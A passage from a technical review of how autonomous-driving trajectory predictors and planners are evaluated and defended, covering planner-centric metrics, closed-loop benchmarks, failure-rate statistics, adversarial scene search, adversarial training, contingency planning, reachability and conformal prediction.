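One remedy is to score an error by how much it changes what the car intends to do. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, did this for object detection, the step before prediction. They trained a neural network on recorded driving to estimate how likely the car is to be at each point of a grid over the next few seconds. They then ran it twice, once with the true objects around the car and once with the detected ones. Their measure, the planning KL divergence (PKL), adds up the differences between the two results:

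PKL = Σ D(P‖Q), with D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln[P(x)/Q(x)].

P(x) is the probability that the car is at point x given the true objects, and Q(x) is the same probability given the detected objects. The first sum runs over the future time steps and the second over the grid. If the detection errors don't change the plan, PKL is zero.

In a simplified example, the grid has only two outcomes at a single time step. Given the true objects, the planner assigns a 90% probability to carrying on and 10% to stopping. A false object in the car's lane reverses these figures, and PKL is 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76. A false object on the far pavement shifts them only to 89% and 11%, and PKL is about 0.0005. A measure that counts false objects would score both mistakes the same.

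When Philion and colleagues applied PKL to a leading detector, the worst score came at a moment when the detector reported a nonexistent object directly in front of the car, which made the planner predict a stop. They also showed people pairs of detection errors that PKL and a standard detection score ranked differently, and asked which error was more dangerous. The answers matched PKL's ranking in 79% of 730 responses, although some participants' comments suggested that they had misunderstood the task.

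PKL depends on the planner behind it. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) points out that scores of this kind are comparable only if they come from the same planner. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation*, objected that one planner may favour predictors whose output happens to suit it. They used a cost function instead, a formula that rates how undesirable a motion is, for example because it comes close to another vehicle. They learned its weights from recorded driving, then calculated how strongly the cost changes when the predicted position of each road user shifts. This sensitivity, g, sets the weight f of that road user's error:

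planning-informed ADE = (1/N) × (f₁ × ADE₁ + … + f_N × ADE_N),

where N is the number of road users. In their worked example, f = 1 + max(0, g_predicted − g_actual).

For example, in a simple simulation of a head-on encounter, two forecasts both have an ADE of 0.075. The forecast that veers into the car's path has a sensitivity of 0.90, and the one that veers away has a sensitivity of 0.21. The sensitivity for the real path is 0.57. The first forecast therefore gets a weight of 1.33 and a planning-informed error of 0.100, while the second gets a weight of 1 and an error of 0.075.

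The ranking is sensible, but this weight increases the penalty only for false alarms. If another car is heading for a collision and the forecast shows it veering away, g_predicted is lower than g_actual, so the weight stays at 1 and the missed danger gets no extra penalty. To catch late braking, a measure would also have to increase the weight when the real path matters more than the predicted one.

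Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, applied the method to nuScenes. The results were somewhat reassuring, because Trajectron++'s most probable forecasts were most accurate for the vehicles that most influenced the car's plan. The road users nearest to the car often had little influence, since many were pedestrians on the pavement. Distance alone is therefore a poor guide to which errors matter.

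### Does a lower error mean better driving?

Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, tested eight predictors in a simulated car and compared each one's error on a dataset with how well the car drove. The simplest predictor assumed that everyone keeps a constant velocity, and the most complex were neural networks that use a map. The dataset came from the same simulator, so unfamiliar traffic could not explain a mismatch between the two. The car was tested with two planners, RVO, which treats forecasts as certain, and DESPOT, which allows for uncertainty and for other drivers' reactions. In each experiment, the car drove 50 scenarios with each predictor. The driving score averaged safety, speed and smoothness.

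Average displacement error (ADE) on the dataset had no significant correlation with the driving score. With the DESPOT planner, less accurate predictors tended to produce slightly higher driving scores, though this trend was not significant either. But ADE measured while the car was driving correlated strongly with the score.

They attribute most of the difference to what they call the dynamics gap. If a predictor makes the car hesitate at a junction, another driver may go first, and the car then faces traffic that isn't in the dataset. They calculate that this gap accounts for 77% of the mismatch with RVO and 70% with DESPOT. But these figures overlap with other explanations. Scoring the best of several candidate paths instead of a single path removed 70% of the mismatch with RVO, so the two shares add up to more than 100%.

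Computing time also mattered, because an accurate forecast is less useful if it leaves the planner too little time to act on it. When DESPOT had to plan in real time, the constant-velocity model, which takes a millisecond, scored 0.753, while LaneGCN, a neural network that takes 24 milliseconds, scored 0.637. When DESPOT had 30 times as long to plan, the scores were 0.761 and 0.742.

Despite the strong correlation, developers still need to run the car in a simulator to measure ADE during driving, and there they could count collisions directly. The safety score was also a proxy, based on the car coming within 1 metre of another road user, because DESPOT rarely caused a collision.

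Bouzidi and colleagues tested newer predictors in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded driving. They chose 50 scenes in which the self-driving car and another road user had to respond to each other, such as merges and pedestrian crossings. They used two planners, one that acts only on the most probable path and one that keeps a contingency plan for each of several possible paths. The table gives the share of scenes in which the self-driving car caused a collision.

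| Forecasts | minADE while driving | Single-path planner | Contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 m | 12% | 2% |
| Wayformer | 0.87 m | 14% | 6% |
| MTR | 0.94 m | 12% | 8% |
| MTR-Mini | 0.98 m | 16% | 2% |
| Simple extrapolation | 1.5 to 2.9 m | 18% | 4% |

The single-path planner collided in six of the 50 scenes even with perfect forecasts, so better prediction could not have prevented those collisions. With the contingency planner, the car drove about equally well until the forecasts were off by 1.3 metres. MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters than MTR and ranked fifth on recorded data, but it had the best overall driving score of the learned predictors with the contingency planner. The collision figures are weak evidence for ranking predictors, since 2% is one scene and 8% is four. The surrounding traffic also replayed its recorded movements, so it could not make room for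 the car.

Forecasts that were inconsistent from one moment to the next caused problems in these tests. The AutoBot models were the least consistent and did worst with the single-path planner, which had to keep changing its plan. Tran and colleagues had found only a weak link between consistency and driving performance. The choice of planner may explain the difference, since the contingency planner was less sensitive to inconsistent forecasts.

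Other recent work mostly supports the view that displacement error is a poor guide. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025), ADE had almost no correlation with closed-loop scores across 83 planners. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven end-to-end systems. UniAD had the smallest error but the second-worst driving score, and the rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would mean that smaller errors always went with better driving. Seven systems are too few to rule out a substantial link. Both papers also measured how far the car's own planned path was from a human driver's, rather than how well the car forecast other vehicles' movements.

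Improving calibration may be more useful than reducing ADE further. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) reports that, on recordings of pedestrians, a planner succeeded more often when the predictor's confidence matched its accuracy, but that modest improvements in calibration made no noticeable difference.

The main evidence that prediction scores do forecast driving performance comes from Waymo. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) describes models that differ only in scale. The larger models had lower errors on recorded data and failed less often in closed-loop simulation. The report argues that earlier studies could have hidden this link by comparing models with different designs and training aims. It counts a run as a failure if the model causes a collision or makes much more or much less progress than the human driver, so the measure reflects imitation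 as well as safety.

These results are compatible. Developers can use displacement error to check whether more training is improving a given design, but it is much less reliable for choosing between designs or choosing a predictor to go with a particular planner. In either use, an average doesn't show how often the car will fail badly.

### How many trials without a failure are enough?

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The approximation equals 5% when pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. So after n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

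Cruise reported one crash like that of June 2022 in more than 123,560 driverless left turns. To show with 95% confidence that new software fails less often than once in 123,560 turns, a company would need about 370,000 turns without a failure. If one failure occurred, it would need about 586,000 turns in total.

A real improvement could easily fail this test. If the new software crashed half as often as once in 123,560 turns, it would have only a 22% chance of completing 370,000 turns without a crash. Software that crashed a tenth as often as once in 123,560 turns would have a 74% chance. The rule also holds only if the software and driving conditions stay the same, so strictly, each update restarts the count.

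Most of those turns would provide no evidence about the fault. If one turn in 1,000 involved a fast car going straight on from a turn lane, the 370,000 turns would include about 370 relevant encounters. A company could stage 370 such encounters in a simulator far sooner and, if they were realistic, learn as much about this fault as it would from all those turns.

The 3/n rule applies only when the trials are a random sample of ordinary driving. If a researcher picks 1,000 difficult scenes and the car passes them all, its failure rate on the road could still be above 3 in 1,000.

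### Searching for difficult scenes

*AdvSim*, which Wang and colleagues built to make complete driving systems fail, automates the choice of scenes. It works as follows:

1. Take a recorded scene and choose one or more vehicles near the self-driving car.
2. Change their starting state, acceleration and steering within set limits, using a model of how a vehicle moves. Rule out paths that hit another road user or cross the self-driving car's recorded path in a way that would cause a collision.
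3. Redraw the lidar data to match, including the areas that the moved vehicles now hide.
4. Run the whole driving system and score its plan. The score rises with collisions, traffic violations, discomfort and distance from the human driver's path.
5. Use the scores so far to choose the next variation.

This black-box search produced more than 4,000 difficult scenes for a range of driving systems. In one, a change in a bus's movement led the car to hit a crossing pedestrian. Training on the generated scenes made the systems safer.

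These scenes show that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen. Some of the 4,000 may involve only discomfort or an odd path, because the score rewards those as well as collisions. The search also keeps the self-driving car on its recorded path when it redraws the lidar data, so it tests the car's plans more than its ability to recover from bad ones.

A 2022 method called STRIVE is designed to keep the scenes believable by searching within a learned model of traffic. The model turns a short list of numbers into movements for all the vehicles in a scene, and most settings produce plausible driving because the model was trained on real recordings. STRIVE adjusts those numbers until the planner under test has a collision. A second search looks for a path that would have avoided the collision, and STRIVE sets aside scenes for which it finds none. This makes the remaining scenes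 more useful for improving a planner. But a learned model is least reliable for behaviour that is rare in its training data, and STRIVE doesn't estimate how often its scenes occur either.

### Making danger common and correcting for it

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, wanted a crash rate as well as a list of failures. They trained the vehicles around the self-driving car to create danger much more often than real drivers do, then corrected for this with importance sampling, a standard statistical method. If a manoeuvre has probability p in real traffic and q in the test, each crash that follows it counts as p/q of a crash.

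Suppose real drivers cut in dangerously in one encounter out of 10,000, and the test vehicles do so in one out of ten. In 1,000 test encounters there are about 100 cut-ins, and the self-driving car crashes in five of them. Each crash counts as 0.0001/0.1, or one thousandth, of a crash, so the estimated rate is 0.005 crashes in 1,000 encounters, or five per million. A test with ordinary traffic would need about a million encounters to produce five crashes.

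Deciding when the surrounding vehicles should create danger is difficult because most recorded driving is uneventful. Feng and colleagues removed the long stretches in which everyone behaved as expected and kept the dangerous moments for training, according to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility for automated vehicles. They report that this speeds up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. They also tested the method with a real car on highway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to add simulated traffic.

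The result is accurate only if the estimate of p is. If dangerous cut-ins are ten times as common as the team assumes, the true crash rate from cut-ins is ten times the estimate. Movement that the test vehicles never produce, such as that of the towed pickup truck in Phoenix, adds nothing to the estimated crash rate, however dangerous it is. The method also estimates an average, so the crash rate can be low even if the car nearly always fails in a particular situation.

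### What current benchmarks test

Popular benchmarks differ in how much the car's decisions affect what happens next. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the first version of NAVSIM as essentially an open-loop test, because the car plans once and the traffic follows a recording. Bench2Drive, built on the CARLA simulator, is fully closed-loop.

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues introduced the second version of NAVSIM as a compromise between open-loop testing and full simulation. The car first plans four seconds of driving from a recorded scene. It then plans again from artificial camera views, prepared in advance, that show the scene from up to 2 metres to either side of where the human driver ended up. The views closest to where the first plan would have taken the car count the most, so the score reflects whether the car can recover from its own small errors. This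 score explained 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores among the 83 planners, compared with 70% for the best earlier open-loop test.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between scores on the original NAVSIM and Bench2Drive across eight systems. The part of the NAVSIM score that measures progress along the route correlated with Bench2Drive scores at 0.83, but the part that measures collisions correlated at only 0.45. All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 for avoiding collisions, so this part barely distinguished them. The agreement between the benchmarks may therefore reflect performance in ordinary driving more than the risk of rare crashes.

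Bench2Drive has 220 routes. Even if they were a random sample of real driving, a system that completed every one without a crash could still, by the 3/n rule, have a crash rate of up to about 1.4% per route, which is far too high to justify putting a car on the road.

Jeon and colleagues found that good closed-loop scores can hide late predictions. They also removed all the other vehicles from scenes, which should have made driving easier, but their models left the road more often. The models apparently relied on other traffic in ways that had little to do with avoiding it.

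*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends at least one test on real recordings and one in which the traffic responds. When a car brakes needlessly, the risk of a crash also depends on how the driver behind behaves. In NAVSIM's second version, simple rules control the surrounding vehicles. A simulated driver that follows such rules is never distracted, so such tests are likely to understate rear-end crashes.

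### Arguments over worst-case testing

The argument for worst-case testing before deployment is that ordinary driving reveals rare failures slowly, as the 3/n rule implies, and other people on public roads bear the risk in the meantime. A search in simulation can find some of these failures before the whole fleet has them. Engineers can also learn from a failure without knowing how often it happens, because the scene may expose a faulty assumption that also affects more common situations.

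The 2022 experiment supports the objection that the result depends on which inputs the tester allows. A company could pass by choosing a narrow set, and a critic could make any car fail by choosing a wide one. Agreeing on the limits in advance and repeating the test at several of them would help. Testers could then look for the smallest change that causes a crash, which is more informative than the largest error at one arbitrary limit. A car that fails after a 20-centimetre drift is more worrying than one that fails only after a metre.

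Some of the crashes may also be impossible for any driver to avoid. If a pedestrian steps out 9 metres in front of a car travelling at 15 m/s, stopping in time requires a deceleration of 12.5 m/s², which is more than tyres can deliver. *AdvSim* partly deals with this by ruling out altered paths that would collide with the one the human driver took. But that only shows that a safe path existed. The human driver never saw the altered movement, and a careful driver who did see it might have braked or swerved and crashed. A fairer check would use a simulated reference driver who knows only what was visible at the time.

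The objection about overcaution is harder to answer, because a car can pass any test that consists only of real dangers by braking at everything. With perfect forecasts, the contingency planner in Bouzidi and colleagues' tests had fewer collisions than the single-path planner but drove at 8.6 m/s on average instead of 9.2, which may be a good trade. SafeDrive, an end-to-end system, had the best safety scores of the eight systems on NAVSIM but fell from third place there to fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang, Jiang and colleagues blame penalties for slow driving, but this is doubtful because the version of Bench2Drive they used for the comparison scores slowness separately.

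The risk of overcaution is a good reason not to use worst-case results alone, but a weaker reason not to run worst-case tests at all. Testers can use the same search to find harmless scenes that make the car brake, as *PlanFuzz* did with boxes at the roadside. A planner tuned on both dangerous and harmless scenes gains nothing by simply braking more often.

### A possible test protocol

A test that takes these objections seriously could work like this:

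1. **Scenes.** Draw them at random from recorded traffic, so that their frequency is known, and keep some of them unaltered.
2. **Limits.** Alter the movement of other road users within what a real vehicle or person can do, and repeat the search with small, medium and large changes. Test towed, skidding and damaged vehicles separately.
3. **Reference driver.** Run each scene with a simulated competent driver who has a stated reaction time and braking strength and no knowledge of what happens next.
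4. **Outcomes.** Let the complete driving system drive in closed loop with a human-like driver behind it. Record the peak deceleration, any collision and the impact speed.
5. **Needless braking.** Whenever the car brakes hard, run the scene again without the braking. If no conflict follows, the braking was needless.
6. **Frequency.** Estimate how often each type of scene occurs in real traffic, and use this to weight the results. List the worst failures separately, whatever their weight.

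The reference driver is useful even in scenes that end in a collision. If a pedestrian steps out 28 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s, a driver who reacts in one second and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs almost 34 metres to stop, and would hit the pedestrian at about 8 m/s. An ADS that reacts in 0.3 seconds needs about 23 metres with the same braking. The scene is therefore a fair test for the ADS, and an impact at more than 8 m/s would be worse than the human result. NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop crash test described in *PrismAD* (2026), already gives full marks for avoiding a collision and partial marks for reducing the impact speed.

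Rerunning the scene in simulation without the braking can show whether a collision would have happened anyway, a question left unresolved in Zoox's San Francisco crash. The answer is only as reliable as the simulator's model of the other road user.

The frequency weights show what a safety improvement costs. The figures below are invented.

| Type of scene | Per million km | Old software | New software |
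|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless drift in the next lane | 10,000 | Brakes hard in 0.1% | Brakes hard in 1% |
| Fast car going straight from a turn lane | 10 | Crashes in 20% | Crashes in 5% |

In a test of the turn-lane scene alone, the new software looks four times as safe. Over a million kilometres, it prevents 1.5 turn-lane crashes but adds 90 needless hard stops. If the two kinds of crash are about equally harmful, the new software is still better when one needless stop in 100 leads to a rear-end crash, which adds 0.9 crashes, but worse when one in 50 does, which adds 1.8.

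Some dangerous scenes will not appear in the recordings, but the 3/n rule gives an upper limit for their frequency. If a company has 10 million kilometres of representative recordings and none contains a vehicle towed at an angle, it can be 95% confident that its cars meet one less than about 0.3 times per million kilometres. If the cars crashed every time, a fleet that drives 100 million kilometres a year could still have up to about 30 such crashes, so the company would have good reason to fix the fault before deployment.

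## Defences in the predictor and in the planner

Developers can make the predictor harder to mislead, or build a planner that can handle wrong forecasts. Zhang and colleagues tried smoothing and augmentation in 2022, but these removed only about a quarter of the error under attack when the attacker designed the attack to get around them. Several later teams used adversarial training instead.

### Training on the worst case

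Ordinary training adjusts a predictor's parameters θ to make its error L small on recorded traffic. Adversarial training tries to reduce the largest error that an attacker could cause:

min_θ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L_θ(X + δ, Y).

X is a vehicle's recorded past and Y is the path it then took. The attacker adds shifts δ to the past positions, none larger than ε, to maximise the error. The developer chooses θ to minimise that maximum, which makes this a min-max problem. Training alternates between the two:

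1. Take a recorded past and future from the training data.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and search for the shifts that raise the error most, usually with a few steps of the gradient method used in white-box attacks.
3. Feed the shifted past to the predictor and compare its forecast with the path the vehicle really took.
4. Adjust the parameters to reduce that error.
5. Repeat with the next recording, searching afresh each time because the parameters have changed.

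This plain version works poorly on some modern predictors. AgentFormer, for example, uses random numbers to generate its candidate paths, which obscures the gradient used in the search. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, Cao and colleagues fixed the random numbers at their most likely values during the search. They also trained on unaltered paths, penalised large changes in the predictor's internal summary of the past, and added realistic paths generated with a vehicle model.

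In *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction* (2022), Jiao, Liu and colleagues made part of a LaneGCN-based predictor represent things a driver would recognise, such as the time gap to the vehicle ahead and whether a car is going straight, left or right. If an attack changed the predicted manoeuvre, the training gave extra weight to correcting that error.

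Each cell in the table gives the ADE in metres in normal traffic, then under an attack with shifts of up to 1 metre.

| Predictor and dataset | Ordinary training | Plain adversarial training | The team's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer, nuScenes | 1.86 / 8.57 | 2.56 / 6.81 | 1.95 / 2.86 |
| LaneGCN, Argoverse 1 | 1.43 / 5.17 | 1.67 / 3.79 | 1.75 / 3.51 |
| LaneGCN, Argoverse 2 | 0.79 / 4.52 | 1.06 / 3.67 | 1.20 / 2.67 |
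| LaneGCN, Apolloscape | 1.78 / 3.93 | 1.87 / 3.68 | 1.87 / 2.90 |

Both teams' versions did better under attack than plain adversarial training. They also increased prediction error in normal traffic, by amounts ranging from 5% for AgentFormer to 52% for LaneGCN on Argoverse 2.

The main AgentFormer result probably overstates the defence's benefit, because the attack limited only how far each position could move and so could use paths that no car could drive. When Cao and colleagues repeated the test with the stricter 2022 attack, the error was 3.34 metres for ordinary AgentFormer and 2.21 metres for the defended version. The defence still removed about three-quarters of the error that the attack had added, compared with 54% for *AdvDO*'s own training against a different attack.

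With the stricter attack, the defence reduces the error by 1.13 metres on each crafted path and increases it by 0.09 metres on each normal one, so it lowers the overall average only if more than about 7% of forecasts involve a crafted path. For LaneGCN on Argoverse 2, the threshold is 18%. Crafted paths are surely far rarer than that in real traffic. Adversarial training is therefore justified only if a few very large errors do more harm than many small ones, which is plausible but can't be settled by measuring ADE.

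Cao and colleagues also connected AgentFormer to a planner. Under attack, there were ten collisions with the ordinary version and none with the defended one. The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, and the team didn't count needless stops. Jiao and colleagues did not run a closed-loop test.

Both teams used white-box attacks, and Jiao and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the whole system. They also tested attacks that were not used in training. Training the predictor only on sideways attacks cut its error under lengthwise attacks from 3.78 to 2.52 metres, so the protection partly carried over. Cao and colleagues trained with two search steps and tested with a stronger, 20-step version of the same attack. Neither paper describes an attack designed to get round its defence.

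Adversarial training may also make the predictor slower to recognise real lane changes, an effect neither paper measured. The training teaches the predictor that a vehicle whose past positions shift by up to a metre will still follow its original path, but real lane changes begin with shifts of that size. Developers could check for a delay by measuring how long the defended predictor takes to detect recorded lane changes.

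### Newer defences for predictors

*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* tests a defence that can work without retraining the predictor. Randomized smoothing runs the predictor on 20 copies of a car's recorded past, each with random noise added, and averages the forecasts. The 2022 smoothing averaged the car's positions instead.

The results of smoothing varied widely. Under attacks of up to 1 metre on left turns, the error of a predictor called ADAPT fell from 2.95 to 1.43 metres, with no loss of accuracy in normal traffic. On the same turns, the error of Trajectron++ fell only from 2.06 to 2.02 metres at best. On German roundabouts, Trajectron++'s error under attack fell from 6.34 to 1.10 metres when the team also added noise during training, but its error in normal traffic more than tripled, from 0.12 to 0.38 metres. This increase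 seems to conflict with the paper's conclusion that smoothing reduces accuracy marginally at most.

The paper also doesn't state whether the attacker recomputed the path against the smoothed predictor. This matters because, as with AgentFormer, randomness can make a gradient search fail without making the predictor safer. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could average over the noise too.

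A certificate avoids this problem by covering every shift up to a certain size, including one chosen by an attacker who knows the defence. *TrajRS* (2026) computes such a size for pedestrian forecasts. For shifts up to that size, the smoothed predictor keeps its best candidate path, or in a stricter version all of them, within a set distance of the true path. More smoothing noise gives tighter bounds but less accurate forecasts, as *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024) points out. With unlimited noise, the predictor would give the same forecast for everyone. The certificate covers only changes to the recorded past, so it can't protect against a pedestrian who walks normally and then turns into the road.

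More varied training data may help even without a special defence. In *STEP* (2025), a platform for comparing predictors, three models trained on the large Argoverse 2 dataset lost less accuracy under attack than the same models trained only on roundabouts. However, the models trained on Argoverse 2 had been the least accurate in normal conditions, so they had less accuracy to lose.

Other recent work trains the driving model in simulated traffic that a second model, the adversary, makes difficult. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes an earlier method, CAT, that picks the movements most likely to cause a collision with the latest version of the driving model. The paper's own method also keeps training the adversary. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) does something similar for planners. Its learned traffic lowered the mean closed-loop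 score from 70.24 to 67.46 across a range of planners, including some that the adversary had not trained against.

Some of the benefit may come simply from training in traffic that reacts. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* used no attacker, but this kind of training cut collision rates by up to 27.0% on nuScenes and 79.5% on a dataset of dense traffic.

### Slowing down before the forecast is certain

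Training cannot remove all prediction errors, because the same drift is sometimes followed by a lane change and sometimes not. A planner can allow for this by choosing an action that works reasonably well in both cases.

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s and may have to stop within 40 metres if another car cuts in. If it brakes at once, it needs a deceleration of 15²/(2 × 40) = 2.8 m/s². If it waits a second to see whether the other car cuts in, it has 25 metres left and needs 4.5 m/s². If it brakes gently at 1.5 m/s² during that second, it slows to 13.5 m/s and covers 14.25 metres. It then needs 13.5²/(2 × 25.75) = 3.5 m/s².

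| Time until the cut-in is certain | Deceleration needed after carrying on | Deceleration needed after gentle braking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.8 m/s² | 2.8 m/s² |
| 1 s | 4.5 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² |
| 2 s | 11.3 m/s² (beyond what tyres allow) | 5.5 m/s² |

If the other car stays in its lane, the self-driving car loses little time. After one second of gentle braking, it can regain its speed in another second by accelerating at 1.5 m/s². It ends up 1.5 metres behind where it would have been, a delay of a tenth of a second. Under the expected-cost rule applied to the Tempe crash, gentle braking therefore makes sense at a much lower probability of danger than a hard stop does. It also shows the driver behind a brake light before any hard braking starts.

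Gentle braking also reduces the effect of an attack. If the planner waits for confirmation before braking harder, a crafted drift that would have caused an emergency stop causes only a brief slowdown. But an attacker who can sustain the false forecast for several seconds will still cause a hard stop.

### Contingency planning

Contingency planning turns this idea into an algorithm. The planner chooses one immediate action and prepares a separate continuation for each predicted future. It commits to a continuation only when it has more evidence. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) traces the approach for road vehicles to work by Hardy and Campbell in 2013.

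Cui, Casas and colleagues (2021), in *LookOut*, developed a version at Uber's self-driving division and the University of Toronto. For each possible first action a, their planner calculates

max_i c(a, Yᵢ) + Σᵢ pᵢ × g(a, Yᵢ)

and picks the action with the lowest total. Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the predicted futures, and pᵢ is the probability of each. The cost c covers the first action, including any collision during it. The cost g is that of the best continuation after that action if future Yᵢ happens.

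The maximum protects the car in the short term, because an action that would cause an immediate collision in any listed future scores badly, however improbable that future is. The sum weighs later costs by their probability, so an unlikely danger later on doesn't make the car brake hard now. Cui and colleagues note that a planner that minimised the worst case over the whole period would brake hard for very improbable events.

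In the cut-in example, suppose the planner must keep any later braking to 4 m/s² or less. If the car continues at full speed for a second, it would then need to brake at 4.5 m/s², but braking at 0.75 m/s² during that second is enough to stay within the limit. A planner restricted to a single plan would have to either brake for a cut-in that may not come or ignore it.

In closed-loop simulations of difficult traffic, replacing a single-plan planner with the contingency planner reduced the number of runs with a collision from 21 of 164 (12.8%) to 13 (7.9%). With so few collisions, chance may explain part of the difference. The car also travelled further, 62.7 metres on average instead of 55.9, and its average deceleration fell slightly, so it was not driving more hesitantly. Bouzidi and colleagues later got results in the same direction.

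Contingency planning fails if the predicted futures don't include the one that happens. Cui and colleagues therefore trained their predictor to produce futures that call for different responses from the car. Without this part of the training, the collision rate rose to 11.0%. In Tempe, the forecasts didn't include the true future until 1.5 seconds before impact, so a contingency planner would have had no reason to slow down before then. According to the review, most contingency planners also don't explicitly assess what is hidden from the car, including other road users.

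Cui and colleagues didn't test an attack, but the formula suggests which kinds would work. A fake lane change adds a false future to the list, but the planner can still delay its decision if the true one remains. An attack that hides a real manoeuvre is more dangerous. If it only lowers the probability of the true future, the maximum still protects the first action. *RACP* (2024) describes a basic formula that weights the separate continuations by probability and adds a measure of risk to handle improbable dangers. Neither approach helps if the attack removes the true future from the list, which Schumann and colleagues' attack on left turns came close to doing.

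### Reachable sets and fixed rules

A planner can avoid relying on a list by considering everything another vehicle could physically do. The reachable set contains every position the vehicle could occupy at a given time, based on its present motion and the limits on its acceleration. If a car in the next lane can accelerate sideways at up to 2 m/s², it can move ½ × 2 × 1² = 1 metre to the side in one second and 4 metres in two. A lane is about 3.5 metres wide, so within two seconds the set includes the self-driving car's lane.

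A crafted path has little effect on this calculation because the set depends on the vehicle's present position and speed rather than on a learned pattern in its past movement. A 20-centimetre shift in position moves the set by 20 centimetres. An error of 0.5 m/s in sideways speed does more harm, moving the set by a metre after two seconds. The guarantee holds only if the vehicle stays within the assumed limits, which a skidding vehicle may exceed.

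The main problem with reachability is that it can make a car too cautious, because a car that had to stay out of every reachable set could hardly drive beside anyone. Researchers therefore often combine reachability with forecasts. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) uses reachability to select which predicted scenarios the car should prepare for, then plans a branch for each, with all branches starting with the same action.

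Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the model used earlier to calculate the safe following distance, reduces the range of behaviour a car must plan for by assuming that others act within reasonable limits. It sets minimum distances lengthwise and sideways. A situation counts as dangerous only when both distances are too short, and the car must then respond, usually by braking at a set minimum rate. Other rules forbid reckless cutting in, require care where the view is blocked, and require a car to avoid a collision if it safely can, even when it has right of way.

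Under these rules, the self-driving car has to brake once a neighbouring vehicle comes too close sideways, but not merely because that vehicle might change lane. A small drift in the middle of the next lane would usually not require braking, so the rules are harder to exploit than a predictor that infers intentions from small movements.

The rules still leave time to respond if the parameters are right. Suppose the car takes 0.5 seconds to react and can reliably brake at 4 m/s². At 15 m/s it needs 7.5 + 28.1 = 35.6 metres to stop, so if an obstacle is 40 metres ahead, it can continue for about 0.3 seconds before it must respond. If the road is wet and it can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 45 metres and is already too close.

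The model is mainly about avoiding blame. A car that follows its rules should not cause a collision as long as the car's sensors are accurate and other road users stay within the assumed limits, but someone else can still hit it. An attacker can also force the car to brake by actually cutting in front of it.

### Margins with a statistical guarantee

Conformal prediction measures how wrong a predictor has been and turns the result into a margin around its forecasts. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, applied it to a simulated car among pedestrians. For a forecast of one moment, the method works as follows:

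1. Set aside K recorded paths that the predictor has not trained on.
2. Run the predictor on each and record the distance between the forecast and the actual position.
3. Sort the K errors from smallest to largest.
4. For an accepted failure probability δ, take error number p, where p is (K + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up. Call it C.
5. Make the planner keep its safety distance from every point within C of the forecast position.

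With 99 recordings and a failure probability of 5%, p is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 1.8 metres, there is at least a 95% probability that the next person will be within 1.8 metres of the forecast. This holds for any predictor, but a bad one will have a large margin.

Covering a whole journey requires much wider margins. Lindemann and colleagues wanted to keep the total failure probability at 5% over 30 moments, so they allowed each moment 5% divided by 30, or about 0.17%. With their 1,500 recordings, this makes p 1,499, so the margin for each moment is the second-largest error in the set. A handful of unusual pedestrians therefore determine how cautiously the car drives near all the others.

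The car came too close to a pedestrian in one of 100 test runs at a junction with four pedestrians. The guarantee would allow about five such runs. The team had made practical changes that the proof doesn't cover, including relaxing the distance constraint, so the result supports the method but doesn't strictly confirm the theorem.

The guarantee rests on two assumptions, and either can fail on a real road.

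**The guarantee holds only if the recordings come from the same kind of traffic as the drive.** A new city or different weather can violate this condition, as *When Environments Shift* (2026) warns. Like good calibration, the guarantee is only an average over all encounters, so the margin could still fail for every vehicle towed at an angle.

An attacker breaks the assumption on purpose. Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues note in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) that attacks often cause a large loss of coverage, so the true outcome falls outside the region much more often than promised. If the margin is 1.8 metres and a crafted path moves the forecast by 3 metres, the car will be outside its circle.

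An attacker can instead try to make the region so large that it becomes useless, as *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) explains. In driving, a huge region could make the car stop needlessly. This attack wouldn't work directly on Lindemann and colleagues' margins, because they fix the sizes in advance, but it could work on a system that widens its margins when a scene looks uncertain.

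One remedy is to measure the predictor's errors under attack. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, found that this can keep coverage close to its target over a range of attack strengths. But the car's margin would then allow for errors that almost never occur, and the car would keep that distance from everyone. Qian and Xing report that adversarial training makes the prediction regions smaller. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* cites a result in which it made them larger, even on unaltered data, so the benefit may depend on the model and the attack.

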